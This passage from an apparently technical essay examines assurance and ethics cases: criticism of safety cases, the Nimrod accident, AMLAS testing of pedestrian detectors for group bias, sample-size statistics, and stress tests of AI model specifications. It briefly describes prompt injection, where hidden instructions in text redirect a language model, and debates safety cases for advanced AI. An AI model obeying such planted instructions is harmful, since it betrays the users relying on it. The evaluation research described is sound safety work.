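Leveson prefers detailed rules based on experience. She thinks a required process leaves applicants no chance to select favourable evidence. Tracy White, another engineer on the list, objected that such rules can lead people to argue that a system is safe because they completed the required tasks, without showing that those tasks were enough for that system. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the same bias did not badly affect reviewers in civil aviation, which follows prescriptive rules.

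Leveson's alternative is harder to adopt for ethics, because regulators have no equivalent of aviation's accident investigations on which to base detailed rules. Her objection to one-sided arguments still applies. Having someone other than the operator search for defeaters, with access to the data and enough money to do the job, would be a sensible response, though it would reduce the bias rather than remove it.

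### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft's design had allowed this for decades, and engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet only the year before.

In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported that the safety case was "riddled with errors", "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The people who produced it assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the document as a formality and did not examine the dangers properly. The project's independent adviser failed to correct this.

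Leveson says in her slides that the investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. That goes further than the verdict above, which condemns this particular safety case. Haddon-Cave also wanted people to remember that safety cases are about managing risk, not assuming safety. That advice would make little sense if he thought the method worthless. Wilkinson therefore criticises Leveson for relying so heavily on one seriously flawed example.

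But the defence that Nimrod was merely a bad safety case has limits. Rae thinks safety cases should work better than prescriptive rules if people do them properly, but he is not convinced that any industry consistently does, except possibly railways. He compares them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles per hour but that everyone drives at 50, so its defenders eventually have to stop calling it safe.

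An ethics case could fail as the Nimrod safety case did if a hospital assumed that its booking tool was fair because nobody had complained in five years. The hospital might take longer to discover the mistake, because an unfair tool may not cause a single event like the crash that exposed the Nimrod case's flaws. Mittelstadt points out that developers may never learn how their decisions affected people, and that those people may not notice either. For example, a patient who waits three weeks too long cannot easily find out that others waited less.

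### Greenblatt's objection and the advanced AI debate

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their policies for managing the dangers of advanced models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing such cases would have bad effects on researchers' thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. This is close to Leveson's worry. Greenblatt also doubts that the companies will be able to make strong safety cases if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, or that they would slow down on their own if they could not. He would rather they collected evidence and reported the risks they found.

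Experience with these arguments is mixed. Joshua Clymer, who has helped design safety cases for advanced AI, says that thinking about them improved his understanding. It led him to consider dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once many people use a model. One researcher's account of his own work is weak evidence, but it does show that trying to support a claim can reveal its flaws.

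Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risks, from the start of design until they retire the system. They think much of the work on AI safety cases mistakenly concentrates on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

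This reply partly answers Greenblatt's objection. A company that starts its case early can still change the system when it finds a problem, while one that starts a week before launch has a strong incentive to explain the problem away. Burr and Leslie also recommend starting ethics cases early. But early evidence can be one-sided too, and the people writing the case still know from its top claim which answer they are expected to reach. The reply also does not address Greenblatt's prediction that companies would go ahead without a good case. A robo-taxi company might carry on after its ethical argument had failed, unless the council could refuse it a licence.

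A report of risks would suit some situations better than a case for acceptability. If a hospital has already decided to install a tool, a frank list of whom it may harm could be more useful to patients than an argument that it is acceptable overall. But the list would not show whether the benefits justified the harms, which the council deciding on the robo-taxis needs to know.

### Ethics as publicity

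Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language to improve its reputation or avoid regulation while changing little. Munn argues that prominent work on ethics lets companies appear ethical without acting ethically. Mittelstadt notes that a company gives up nothing by signing a vague code and can immediately look more trustworthy. Such commitments also give politicians a reason not to legislate.

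Producing an ethics case takes more work than signing a pledge, and it exposes an organisation to more criticism because the case contains claims that can turn out to be false. It may also be more persuasive. A robo-taxi company could publish a neat diagram with justice at the top and dozens of boxes beneath it, but withhold the evidence as commercially secret. Few visitors to its website would notice that the diagram was a pattern and not a completed case, and careful drawing would make it look more thorough.

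People disagree about whether companies have used safety cases this way. Leveson says that some of the companies promoting them in the United States wanted to escape strict standards and write whatever they liked. Her evidence is conversations with officials, lawyers and engineers who contacted her about her paper, and she calls it only her personal experience. Wilkinson replies that Britain adopted offshore safety cases because of Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha, not to please the industry, and that companies found them neither cheap nor easy. Both could be right, since a compulsory case that a regulator can reject is harder for a company to use as publicity than a voluntary one.

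Outside auditors could check a company's claims against its evidence, but Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the arrangements for third-party ethics audits as skeletal. It also sees gaps in the processes for ensuring that companies change their systems afterwards. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may hesitate to publish a damaging report. Until reviewers can see the evidence and publish their findings, a polished ethics case deserves little more trust than the company's advertising.

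### Whether anyone has shown that assurance cases work

Researchers have found little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) acknowledge that proponents have claimed many benefits for safety cases and that some criticisms, including confirmation bias, are credible. They point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work and are worth their cost.

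Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA studied techniques for calculating how much confidence an assurance argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of these techniques seldom tested them with controlled experiments or historical studies, and usually offered one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Work on ethics cases often has the same weakness. The robo-taxi example shows how someone could fill in PRAISE, but it cannot show that doing so leads to better decisions.

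The evidence for safety cases consists largely of what people in the industry say about them. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's offshore regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on whether the regulations improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

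Leveson claimed that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson says that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea figures do not support it. Leveson also argues that civil aviation has one of the best safety records without using safety cases. That comparison also proves little, since aviation differs from oil drilling in many other ways, and Leveson herself warns of this kind of problem when others compare countries.

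Defenders say that a lack of evidence for a benefit is not evidence that there is none. This is fair when the benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose an industry has a major disaster once every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise from about 61% to about 78%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work, and even a very useful method might go unproven for a generation.

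The same reply is less convincing for ethics cases, because many of the harms they cover are common. A hospital books thousands of appointments a year, so researchers could compare waiting times at hospitals that wrote an ethics case with those at similar hospitals that did not. They could also test whether explicit arguments help critics by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a booking tool, with several faults hidden in it, and adding a structured argument for one group only. If the group with the argument found fewer faults, that would support Leveson's worry, but if it found more, defenders would have better evidence than the history of oil platforms now gives them.

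## Specifying and testing an ethical claim about a trained component

SLEEC rules suit behaviour that people can describe, such as when a robot should open the curtains. Nobody has written a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian, who may be running, bending down or half hidden behind a van, so engineers train software on labelled photographs instead. A robo-taxi operator's claim that its cars treat pedestrians fairly is therefore a claim about software whose exact behaviour nobody wrote down.

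### Training data in place of a specification

In conventional software, an engineer turns a requirement into a design, a programmer turns the design into code, and a tester checks the code against the requirement. When a test fails, someone can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code and the part of the design behind them.

Machine learning replaces much of this chain. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), developers typically use representative data sets instead of detailed software specifications. Each training example pairs an input *x* with the correct label *y*. One frame from a high-definition camera is an input of over six million numbers, and its label might give the position of each pedestrian. Developers assume that some unknown function *f* gives the right label for every image. Training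 approximates *f* with another function, *h*, by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones.

The data and the loss therefore act as part of the specification, and they can settle ethical questions that nobody has discussed. Suppose a training set shows 97,000 adults and 3,000 children, and the loss counts every missed person equally. A change to the model that finds another 970 adults but misses another 900 children will reduce the loss, so training will favour it even though no engineer decided that children matter less. The engineers could give more weight to errors on children, but then they would have to decide how much more.

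*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) observes that developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data, which is convenient because they don't have to spell them out. This is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because the data may contain few examples of them. Someone still has to write concrete requirements to test the model against.

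### The semantic gap and its consequences

Engineers call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification says the semantic gap. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace it to three sources:

- **A complex environment.** City streets contain people and vehicles of many kinds, and they keep changing. New forms of transport appear, and pedestrians may behave differently once driverless cars are common.
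- **A complex system.** A model might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could not tell the frames apart.
- **The transfer of decisions from people to machines.** A human driver uses judgement when the rules run out, for instance by crossing a solid white line to pass an obstacle. Without a driver, the designers have to decide in advance what the car should do.

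The gap also appears in systems that only give advice. Burton and colleagues describe AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 measurements to assign a patient to one of 750 states and ignores how the patient got there. Its designers wanted it to help cure patients, but they had to specify this as choosing actions likely to lead to higher-scoring states. Because the system receives only the recorded numbers, it might recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor can see that the patient's body already holds too much.

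With machine learning, developers no longer have to describe the task in full, but Burton and colleagues argue that developers now face the difficulty of showing that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. They can make this easier by restricting the cars to mapped streets and good weather, adding other kinds of sensor, or keeping a safety driver, but each of these makes the service less useful or more expensive. Researchers have not yet solved this problem. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, claim only that a combination of new methods "may go some way" towards matching the assurance of conventional safety-critical systems.

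The same three sources create what Burton and colleagues call a responsibility gap. People usually deserve moral blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about the likely consequences of their actions. An engineer who trained a pedestrian detector did not choose for it to miss a particular cyclist and may have had no way to foresee that it would. But negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a company that never checked how well its detector recognises children could still deserve blame when the detector misses one.

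There is also a gap in liability for compensation. Under English law, an employer normally has to compensate the victim of an employee's negligent driving at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule does not apply when software replaces the driver, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a civil wrong. Unless Parliament has made a special rule for that kind of machine, the victim must prove that the operator itself was at fault, or sue the manufacturer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the victim does not have to prove the manufacturer's fault, but must still prove a defect. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, which is a problem when software changes in use. This matters to an ethics case because an injured pedestrian might have to bear the loss alone.

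Burton and colleagues suggest that multidisciplinary teams use reflective equilibrium, which is also the final step of a PRAISE argument, to decide what a system should do in borderline situations. A fuller specification would give developers more control and knowledge, and therefore more responsibility. It would not help with behaviour that results from events after the design stage.

### From a principle to a test

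AMLAS, the University of York method that Hawkins and colleagues set out, links a requirement on a whole system to evidence about one trained model. It has six stages, each with its own argument pattern in GSN. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the process produces 34 evidence documents.

Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS for safety and exclude requirements that do not affect safety. An operator can therefore use it for a claim about who is more likely to be hit, but not for a claim about whether filming pedestrians respects their privacy. AMLAS also deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before release.

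The table follows one ethical claim through the process. The system requirement is adapted from an example by Hawkins and colleagues, and the limits for each group are invented.

| Step | AMLAS stage | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Before AMLAS | The robo-taxis do not expose any group of pedestrians to materially higher risk. |
| Hazard | Before AMLAS | A taxi does not notice someone on a crossing in time to stop. |
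| System requirement | 1. Scoping | When the taxi is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector locates everyone on or close to it. |
| Performance requirement | 2. Requirements | In single images, the detector misses at most 5% of each listed group, and no group's miss rate is more than 1 percentage point above that of all other pedestrians. |
| Data requirement | 3. Data | The images show every listed group by day and by night, in large enough numbers to measure each miss rate. |
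| Choice of model | 4. Learning | The chosen model meets the performance requirement in the developers' own tests. |
| Test | 5. Verification | The model meets the requirement on images that the developers have never seen. |
| Use | 6. Deployment | The taxi detects unsuitable conditions, and the operator repeats the tests after every update. |

To turn the principle into a hazard, the operator has to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is "material". This step also narrows risk to how reliably the detector recognises people. A person's risk also depends on how often she meets a taxi. Residents of a street that the taxis use all day could face four times the risk of people elsewhere, even if the detector recognised everyone equally well.

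At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 50 metres in under four seconds. To turn the hazard into a system requirement, the engineers have to judge whether that is enough time to brake. They also divide the work between components. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lower standard for a trained component if other equipment backs it up. This is fair only if the backup works for the people the camera tends to miss.

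AMLAS assumes that the people responsible for the whole system have set the right safety requirements. York covers that earlier work in separate guidance, most recently *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). If nobody considered wheelchair users when setting the requirements, a team could complete all six stages of AMLAS without noticing the omission.

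**From system requirement to performance requirement.** The requirement that a system "locates everyone" has to be expressed as a number. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a requirement to identify any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If 3% of pedestrians are children, a detector that finds 95% of adults but only 30% of children would find 93.05% of people overall and pass. The table therefore sets a limit for each group. However, a limit of 1 percentage point on the difference between groups permits miss rates of 1% and 2%, even though people in the second group are twice as likely to be missed. A limit on the ratio of the miss rates would rule this out, but it would also treat a difference between 0.01% and 0.02% as equally serious.

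**From performance requirement to data requirement.** Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They mention a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. They also cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion rather than by majority vote.

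Developers cannot balance groups that they have not labelled. Few existing data sets distinguish people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians. *PMMA* (2026) addresses this shortage with more than 28,000 street images from Montreal, covering nine categories of pedestrian with mobility aids. A company that relied on data sets without these labels could report equal results for every group it measured and still not know how its system performs for people who use mobility aids.

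Training usually produces several candidate models, and one may do better on children while another does better on cyclists. Hawkins and colleagues note that the right trade-off may differ between town and country. If engineers pick the model with the highest overall score, they make this trade-off without discussing it.

People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on images kept from the development team, because developers who know the test images may adjust the model to fit them. Engineers can sometimes add a mathematical proof, for example that small changes to the pixels of one image will not change the model's answer. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, such a proof is little evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

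### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences for eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature. The researchers used 8,311 street images from four data sets and had two people independently label pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child. They used existing labels for skin tone, but these covered only the American images. They counted a person as detected if the detector's box overlapped enough with the correct one.

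| Group | Average miss rate | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The average gap was about 20 percentage points, and a child was almost twice as likely to be missed. Overall, the gaps by sex and skin tone were not significant. At night, however, six of the eight detectors missed female pedestrians significantly more often than male pedestrians. A company that looked only at the overall figures for men and women would not have found this.

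A detector called CSP had the smallest gap in miss rate between adults and children, at 12.7 points, but it missed half of the children. Faster R-CNN had a gap of 20.8 points and missed 26% of the children. A limit on the gap alone would favour CSP, although children would be safer with Faster R-CNN. The performance requirement in the table therefore limits each group's miss rate as well as the gap.

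An earlier comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found an age gap, with all of the 24 best methods missing children more often than adults. Children are smaller, they run and bend down more, and they appear less often in street photographs, partly because they are at school for much of the day. More photographs of children could help with the last of these causes but not with the difference in size.

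Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They compared postures instead of demographic groups and found that detectors more often missed people who had their legs together or stood side-on to the car. The second result is worrying because people seen from the side are often crossing the road. It also suggests that an operator could compare detection rates for every legally protected group and still overlook a dangerous difference.

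Both studies tested detectors on single photographs, so neither measured how often a commercial robo-taxi would fail to stop. A car can combine many frames and several kinds of sensor, which might narrow a gap in detection between groups but can also widen it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several frames. Suppose it uses five frames, and the detector misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in each one. If errors in different frames were independent, the car would miss about 6% of adults and 32% of children. Children would then be more than five times as likely as adults to be missed, compared with twice as likely in a single frame.

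### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the operator claims that its taxis fail to react to fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians at crossings, and a test finds no failures. Whether this supports the claim depends on the size of the test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a bound of about 3/*n*.

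After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The operator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support its claim. One failure in those 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the operator would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records 15 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 33 minutes, but most of them show the same people again. If a detector misses a boy in a dark coat, it will probably miss him in the next frame too. Statisticians can estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per person and *r* is the correlation between the detector's results on frames of the same person. With 15 frames per person and a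 correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 8, so 30,000 frames are equivalent to only about 3,750 independent trials.

Comparing two groups requires large samples as well. Suppose the detector misses 2% of adults and 3% of children in tests on 1,000 images of each. The 95% interval for the gap is

0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000),

or about −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The detector might be slightly better at finding children, or it might miss them far more often than the 1-point limit allows. With 10,000 images per group and the same miss rates, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The operator could then be fairly sure that children are at a disadvantage, but still not whether the gap is within the limit.

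The burden of proof therefore matters. Li and colleagues used a standard test, in which they assumed that two groups have the same miss rate and looked for evidence against it. That is reasonable for researchers trying to find bias. But if a regulator used the same test to approve robo-taxis, a company could pass by testing too few children, because the result with 1,000 images is not statistically significant. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit. To meet the 1-point limit, the company would then need about 1,500 images of each group if both had an observed miss rate of 2%, and about 6,800 of each if the rates were 2% and 2.5%.

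Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that with more than 100,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences become statistically significant. They therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference independently of the number of people tested, and treat values of 0.6 or more as a high impact. But miss rates of 2% and 3% give an *h* of only 0.06, although the second group is missed 50% more often. Statistical conventions therefore cannot determine how much extra danger is acceptable.

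### Small and overlapping groups

Li and colleagues labelled 19,524 adults but only 591 children. Their night-time percentages imply that just 71 of these children were in images taken after dark. One of the best detectors, Cascade R-CNN, missed 34% of those 71, so its true miss rate could plausibly be from 23% to 45%. It missed only 7% of adults at night, so there is little doubt that a gap exists. But 71 children are too few to show that a better detector keeps the gap below 1 percentage point.

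Some groups are much smaller. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a team filming ordinary streets would have to record two million people to find 10,000 wheelchair users. The team could ask volunteers to cross a test track instead, but volunteers who know they are in a test may not move as they would when carrying shopping home in the rain.

People also belong to several groups at once. Three age bands, two sexes, three skin tones, the presence or absence of a mobility aid, and day or night make 72 combinations. Testing 10,000 people in each would require 720,000 people in total. If the team ran a separate significance test for each combination at the usual 5% level, it should expect three or four false alarms even if the detector treated everyone equally. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make real differences harder to find.

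Statisticians can get more precise estimates for small groups by assuming that these groups resemble larger ones. For example, they might estimate the miss rate for girls in wheelchairs from the results for girls and for wheelchair users. This assumption could hide the problem the team is looking for, such as a detector that mistakes a small person in a wheelchair for a pushchair. An operator writing an honest ethics case would state which groups it could not test well enough and how it has protected them, perhaps by making the taxis slow down near every crossing.

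### New conditions and new versions

All these calculations assume that the test images resemble what the taxis will encounter. Engineers call a change in conditions that breaks this assumption distribution shift. In Li and colleagues' results, CSP missed 29% of adults by day and 63% at night. Even a very large daytime test would have greatly underestimated how many adults it misses after dark.

If the operator has tested day and night separately, it can adjust for a change in the share of driving done at night. At the average miss rates for adults, a service that does 10% of its driving at night would have a miss rate of about 21%, and one that does 40% at night would have a rate of about 26%. The operator cannot adjust for conditions absent from the data. Li and colleagues could not study fog or snow because their images contained too little of either. The taxis may also change the conditions.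 If pedestrians learn that the cars always stop, more of them may step out without looking, and no test before the launch would include this behaviour.

Retraining produces a new model, and the old test results describe only the previous one. An update that improves average performance could still make the detector worse for a small group. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to repeat the deployment process for every update. Much of the earlier work, including the choice of groups and the labelled images, may be reusable, but the operator needs new test results.

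Running both versions on the same images reduces the number of images needed to detect a decline. Suppose the new version finds 20 children whom the old one missed, but misses 40 whom the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. This is useful evidence of a decline, even if the images show 10,000 children and the overall miss rate has risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

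But a company that uses the same images for every update will gradually fit its models to them. Repeated testing can also let an inadequate version pass by luck. If the company tests 20 inadequate versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer therefore needs to know about the failed versions as well as the one submitted.

### What monitoring can restore

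Developers can replace some of the lost evidence once the taxis are in use. Hawkins and colleagues want the system to check the assumptions behind its tests, for instance by measuring the light or comparing camera images with the training data. They also want developers to log the model's errors and show that the car responds to them safely. Every journey can add trials under real conditions, including ones nobody thought to test.

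The errors that matter most are the hardest to record, because a detector's output contains no trace of a pedestrian it missed. The operator needs another source of information, such as a laser sensor that registers an object where the camera found nothing, or reviewers who check a random sample of the footage. To find out whether the errors fall mainly on one group, the reviewers must also label pedestrians by age, skin tone or disability. This means keeping and studying footage of people who never agreed to it, so the operator may have to accept weaker evidence about fairness to protect their privacy.

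Monitoring also finds many problems only after someone has been exposed to them. If a new version is worse at recognising children, the operator may discover this only after thousands of encounters with them. A "shadow" trial avoids some of the danger by running the new software in the car while the old version drives, so that engineers can compare what the two versions detect. They can collect evidence from the same streets and seasons in which the new version will work, but they cannot see how pedestrians would have reacted to its driving.

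The operator must also decide what the taxi should do when monitoring shows that an assumption no longer holds. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car tested only in daylight returns control to a human driver when it gets too dark. A robo-taxi has no driver to take over, so if fog sets in and the operator has no evidence about how the taxi performs in fog, the taxi has to find a safe place to stop, and the service has to stay closed until the fog clears.

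## General-purpose models, whose behaviour and uses nobody specified in full

The engineers who train a pedestrian detector cannot write down exactly how it should recognise people, but they know what it is for. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single use. People may use the same model to translate a lease, mark school essays, sort job applications or find company. Its developers therefore have no full description of its behaviour and no list of the situations in which that behaviour will matter.

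### When the uses are open-ended

An operator using PRAISE begins by listing the people who gain from a system or bear its risks. For robo-taxis this list is long but finite, whereas every new use of a language model adds people to it. Many of them may never know that the model affected them, such as job applicants whose letters a recruiter feeds into it. The same person can also gain from one use and lose from another. For example, a freelance translator may use a model to write her invoices while her clients use it to replace her.

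The developer could make claims only about the model and leave claims about each use to whoever builds on it. A hospital that turned the model into an advice service for patients would write its own ethics case and cite the developer's evidence. This division of labour is sensible, but the hospital would depend on a model that it could not fully inspect or prevent from changing.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why traditional safety cases fit general-purpose models badly. Aircraft engineers decide what a system should do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training it. Further training or a differently worded prompt can change what the model does. Some weaknesses appear only in realistic tests. One is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions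 in text the model will read.

A correct answer is also harder to define. Two people can check whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but they may disagree about how a chatbot should comfort a grieving man. Developers therefore often argue that the model does no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues' case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Matching the scores of experienced officials would be evidence of fairness only if those officials had been fair, which perhaps nobody has checked.

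Updates are another problem. A robo-taxi operator that retrains its own detector knows it needs new test results, but the hospital may not know anything has changed, because the model's supplier can alter it without notice. If nurses review 2,000 of the service's answers in March and the supplier changes the model in April, the review describes a system that patients no longer use. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases with version numbers and links to current measurements, stored in a registry that outside bodies could consult. A registry would help people notice out-of-date evidence, but somebody would still have to repeat the review.

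### Intended behaviour in ordinary language

Some developers now publish model specs, documents that describe how their models should behave in general. Chan explains in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that these specs give insight into decisions about high-stakes situations, such as conversations with children or with people who have delusions.

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new version of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to create artificial examples and to rank possible responses. Anthropic moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but kept a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

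OpenAI's Model Spec contains more detailed rules. Each section has one of five levels of authority, and when rules at different levels conflict, the higher one prevails. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new guidance on how models should relate to teenagers, a clearer account of how they should handle false premises, and a new section on being clear about their own capabilities and limits.

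Engineers could test a model against these documents, but the documents are only partly specifications. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objected that Anthropic's earlier constitution did not specify the intended behaviour when values conflict, because it left the model to balance competing principles. The objection applies at least as strongly to the 2026 version, apart from its absolute limits. Principles can cover situations nobody foresaw, whereas the fixed rule about assent in the care robot example failed to cover the unconscious person. But when principles allow several different replies, a tester cannot mark any of them as wrong.

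The Model Spec also needs interpretation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain that when OpenAI tests its models against the document, it adds a short note for each test prompt explaining what compliance means in that case. They say the Model Spec should be sufficient in theory, but the notes make grading more accurate in practice. Some of what OpenAI intends is therefore in the notes and not in the Model Spec.

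A model learns from examples and rankings that people and other models produce with a specification in mind, whereas a programmer tries to implement the specification itself. When two principles in the specification conflict, whoever ranks the responses has to choose between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the preferences that language models state with the choices they make, notes that this introduces substantial discretion into the rankings. The rankers' decisions affect the trained model but may never appear in the published specification, so the semantic gap remains.

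### Stress tests with conflicting values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, created situations in which values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a request that made the two values hard to satisfy together, plus two variants in which the user strongly favoured one value.

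A user who is about to address a company's board asks a model for a paragraph, without caveats, saying that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Adding a warning would go against his instructions, but following them exactly may mislead the board.

The researchers produced more than 410,000 usable requests and identified about 300,000 distinct enough to analyse. They sent these to 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values in a request, they scored every reply from 0 (strongly opposes) to 6 (strongly favours). They then calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and the other six score 2.

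At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially from one another. The researchers designed the scenarios to cause difficulty, so these figures don't estimate how often models disagree in everyday use. Companies also have different aims for their models, so a disagreement between Claude and Grok is not evidence of a fault in either company's document.

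Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the five OpenAI models, which OpenAI trains to follow the same Model Spec. Three models from different companies read the Spec and decided by majority vote whether each reply complied. In the table, "fail" includes replies that the judges found ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
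|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most for the quality of the document. If five models give very different replies and none complies, there may be no reply that would. This is not certain, because models from one company may share a flaw. The researchers therefore also read examples, and found several kinds of problem:

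- **Contradiction.** OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, a model breaks one principle by answering and the other by refusing.
- **Vagueness.** Models should take an "objective point of view", but it is unclear what that means when a user asks about charging different prices in rich and poor regions. One reply emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market, and the judges faulted both.
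- **Too little detail.** Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself, while others offered nothing more, yet the judges rated all the replies as equally compliant.

The judges' verdicts often differed. Any two judges reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 replies. The three scored 0.42 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One reply was a homeschool science curriculum for a parent who wanted no mention of evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omissions as a failure of factual accuracy. An ethics case that claimed a model "complies with the Model Spec" would therefore need to define compliance, just as the hospital had to define "fairly".

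### Looking for contradictions in the text

A year later, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a flawed document. Models may disagree because of differences in training or ability. They may also all resolve a contradiction the same way and so show no disagreement. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec directly.

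Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English instead of translating them into logic, as SLEEC researchers would, because translation can lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They divided the document into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and used Claude Opus 5 to search each group for conflicts. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

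After five searches of every group, they had 13 possible inconsistencies. Two human reviewers accepted five.

| Situation | One rule | The conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to faulty code and nothing else in the reply | Leave everything else unchanged | Produce code that runs |
| A law requires the model to omit information and not to mention the omission | Obey the law | Tell the user about legally required omissions |
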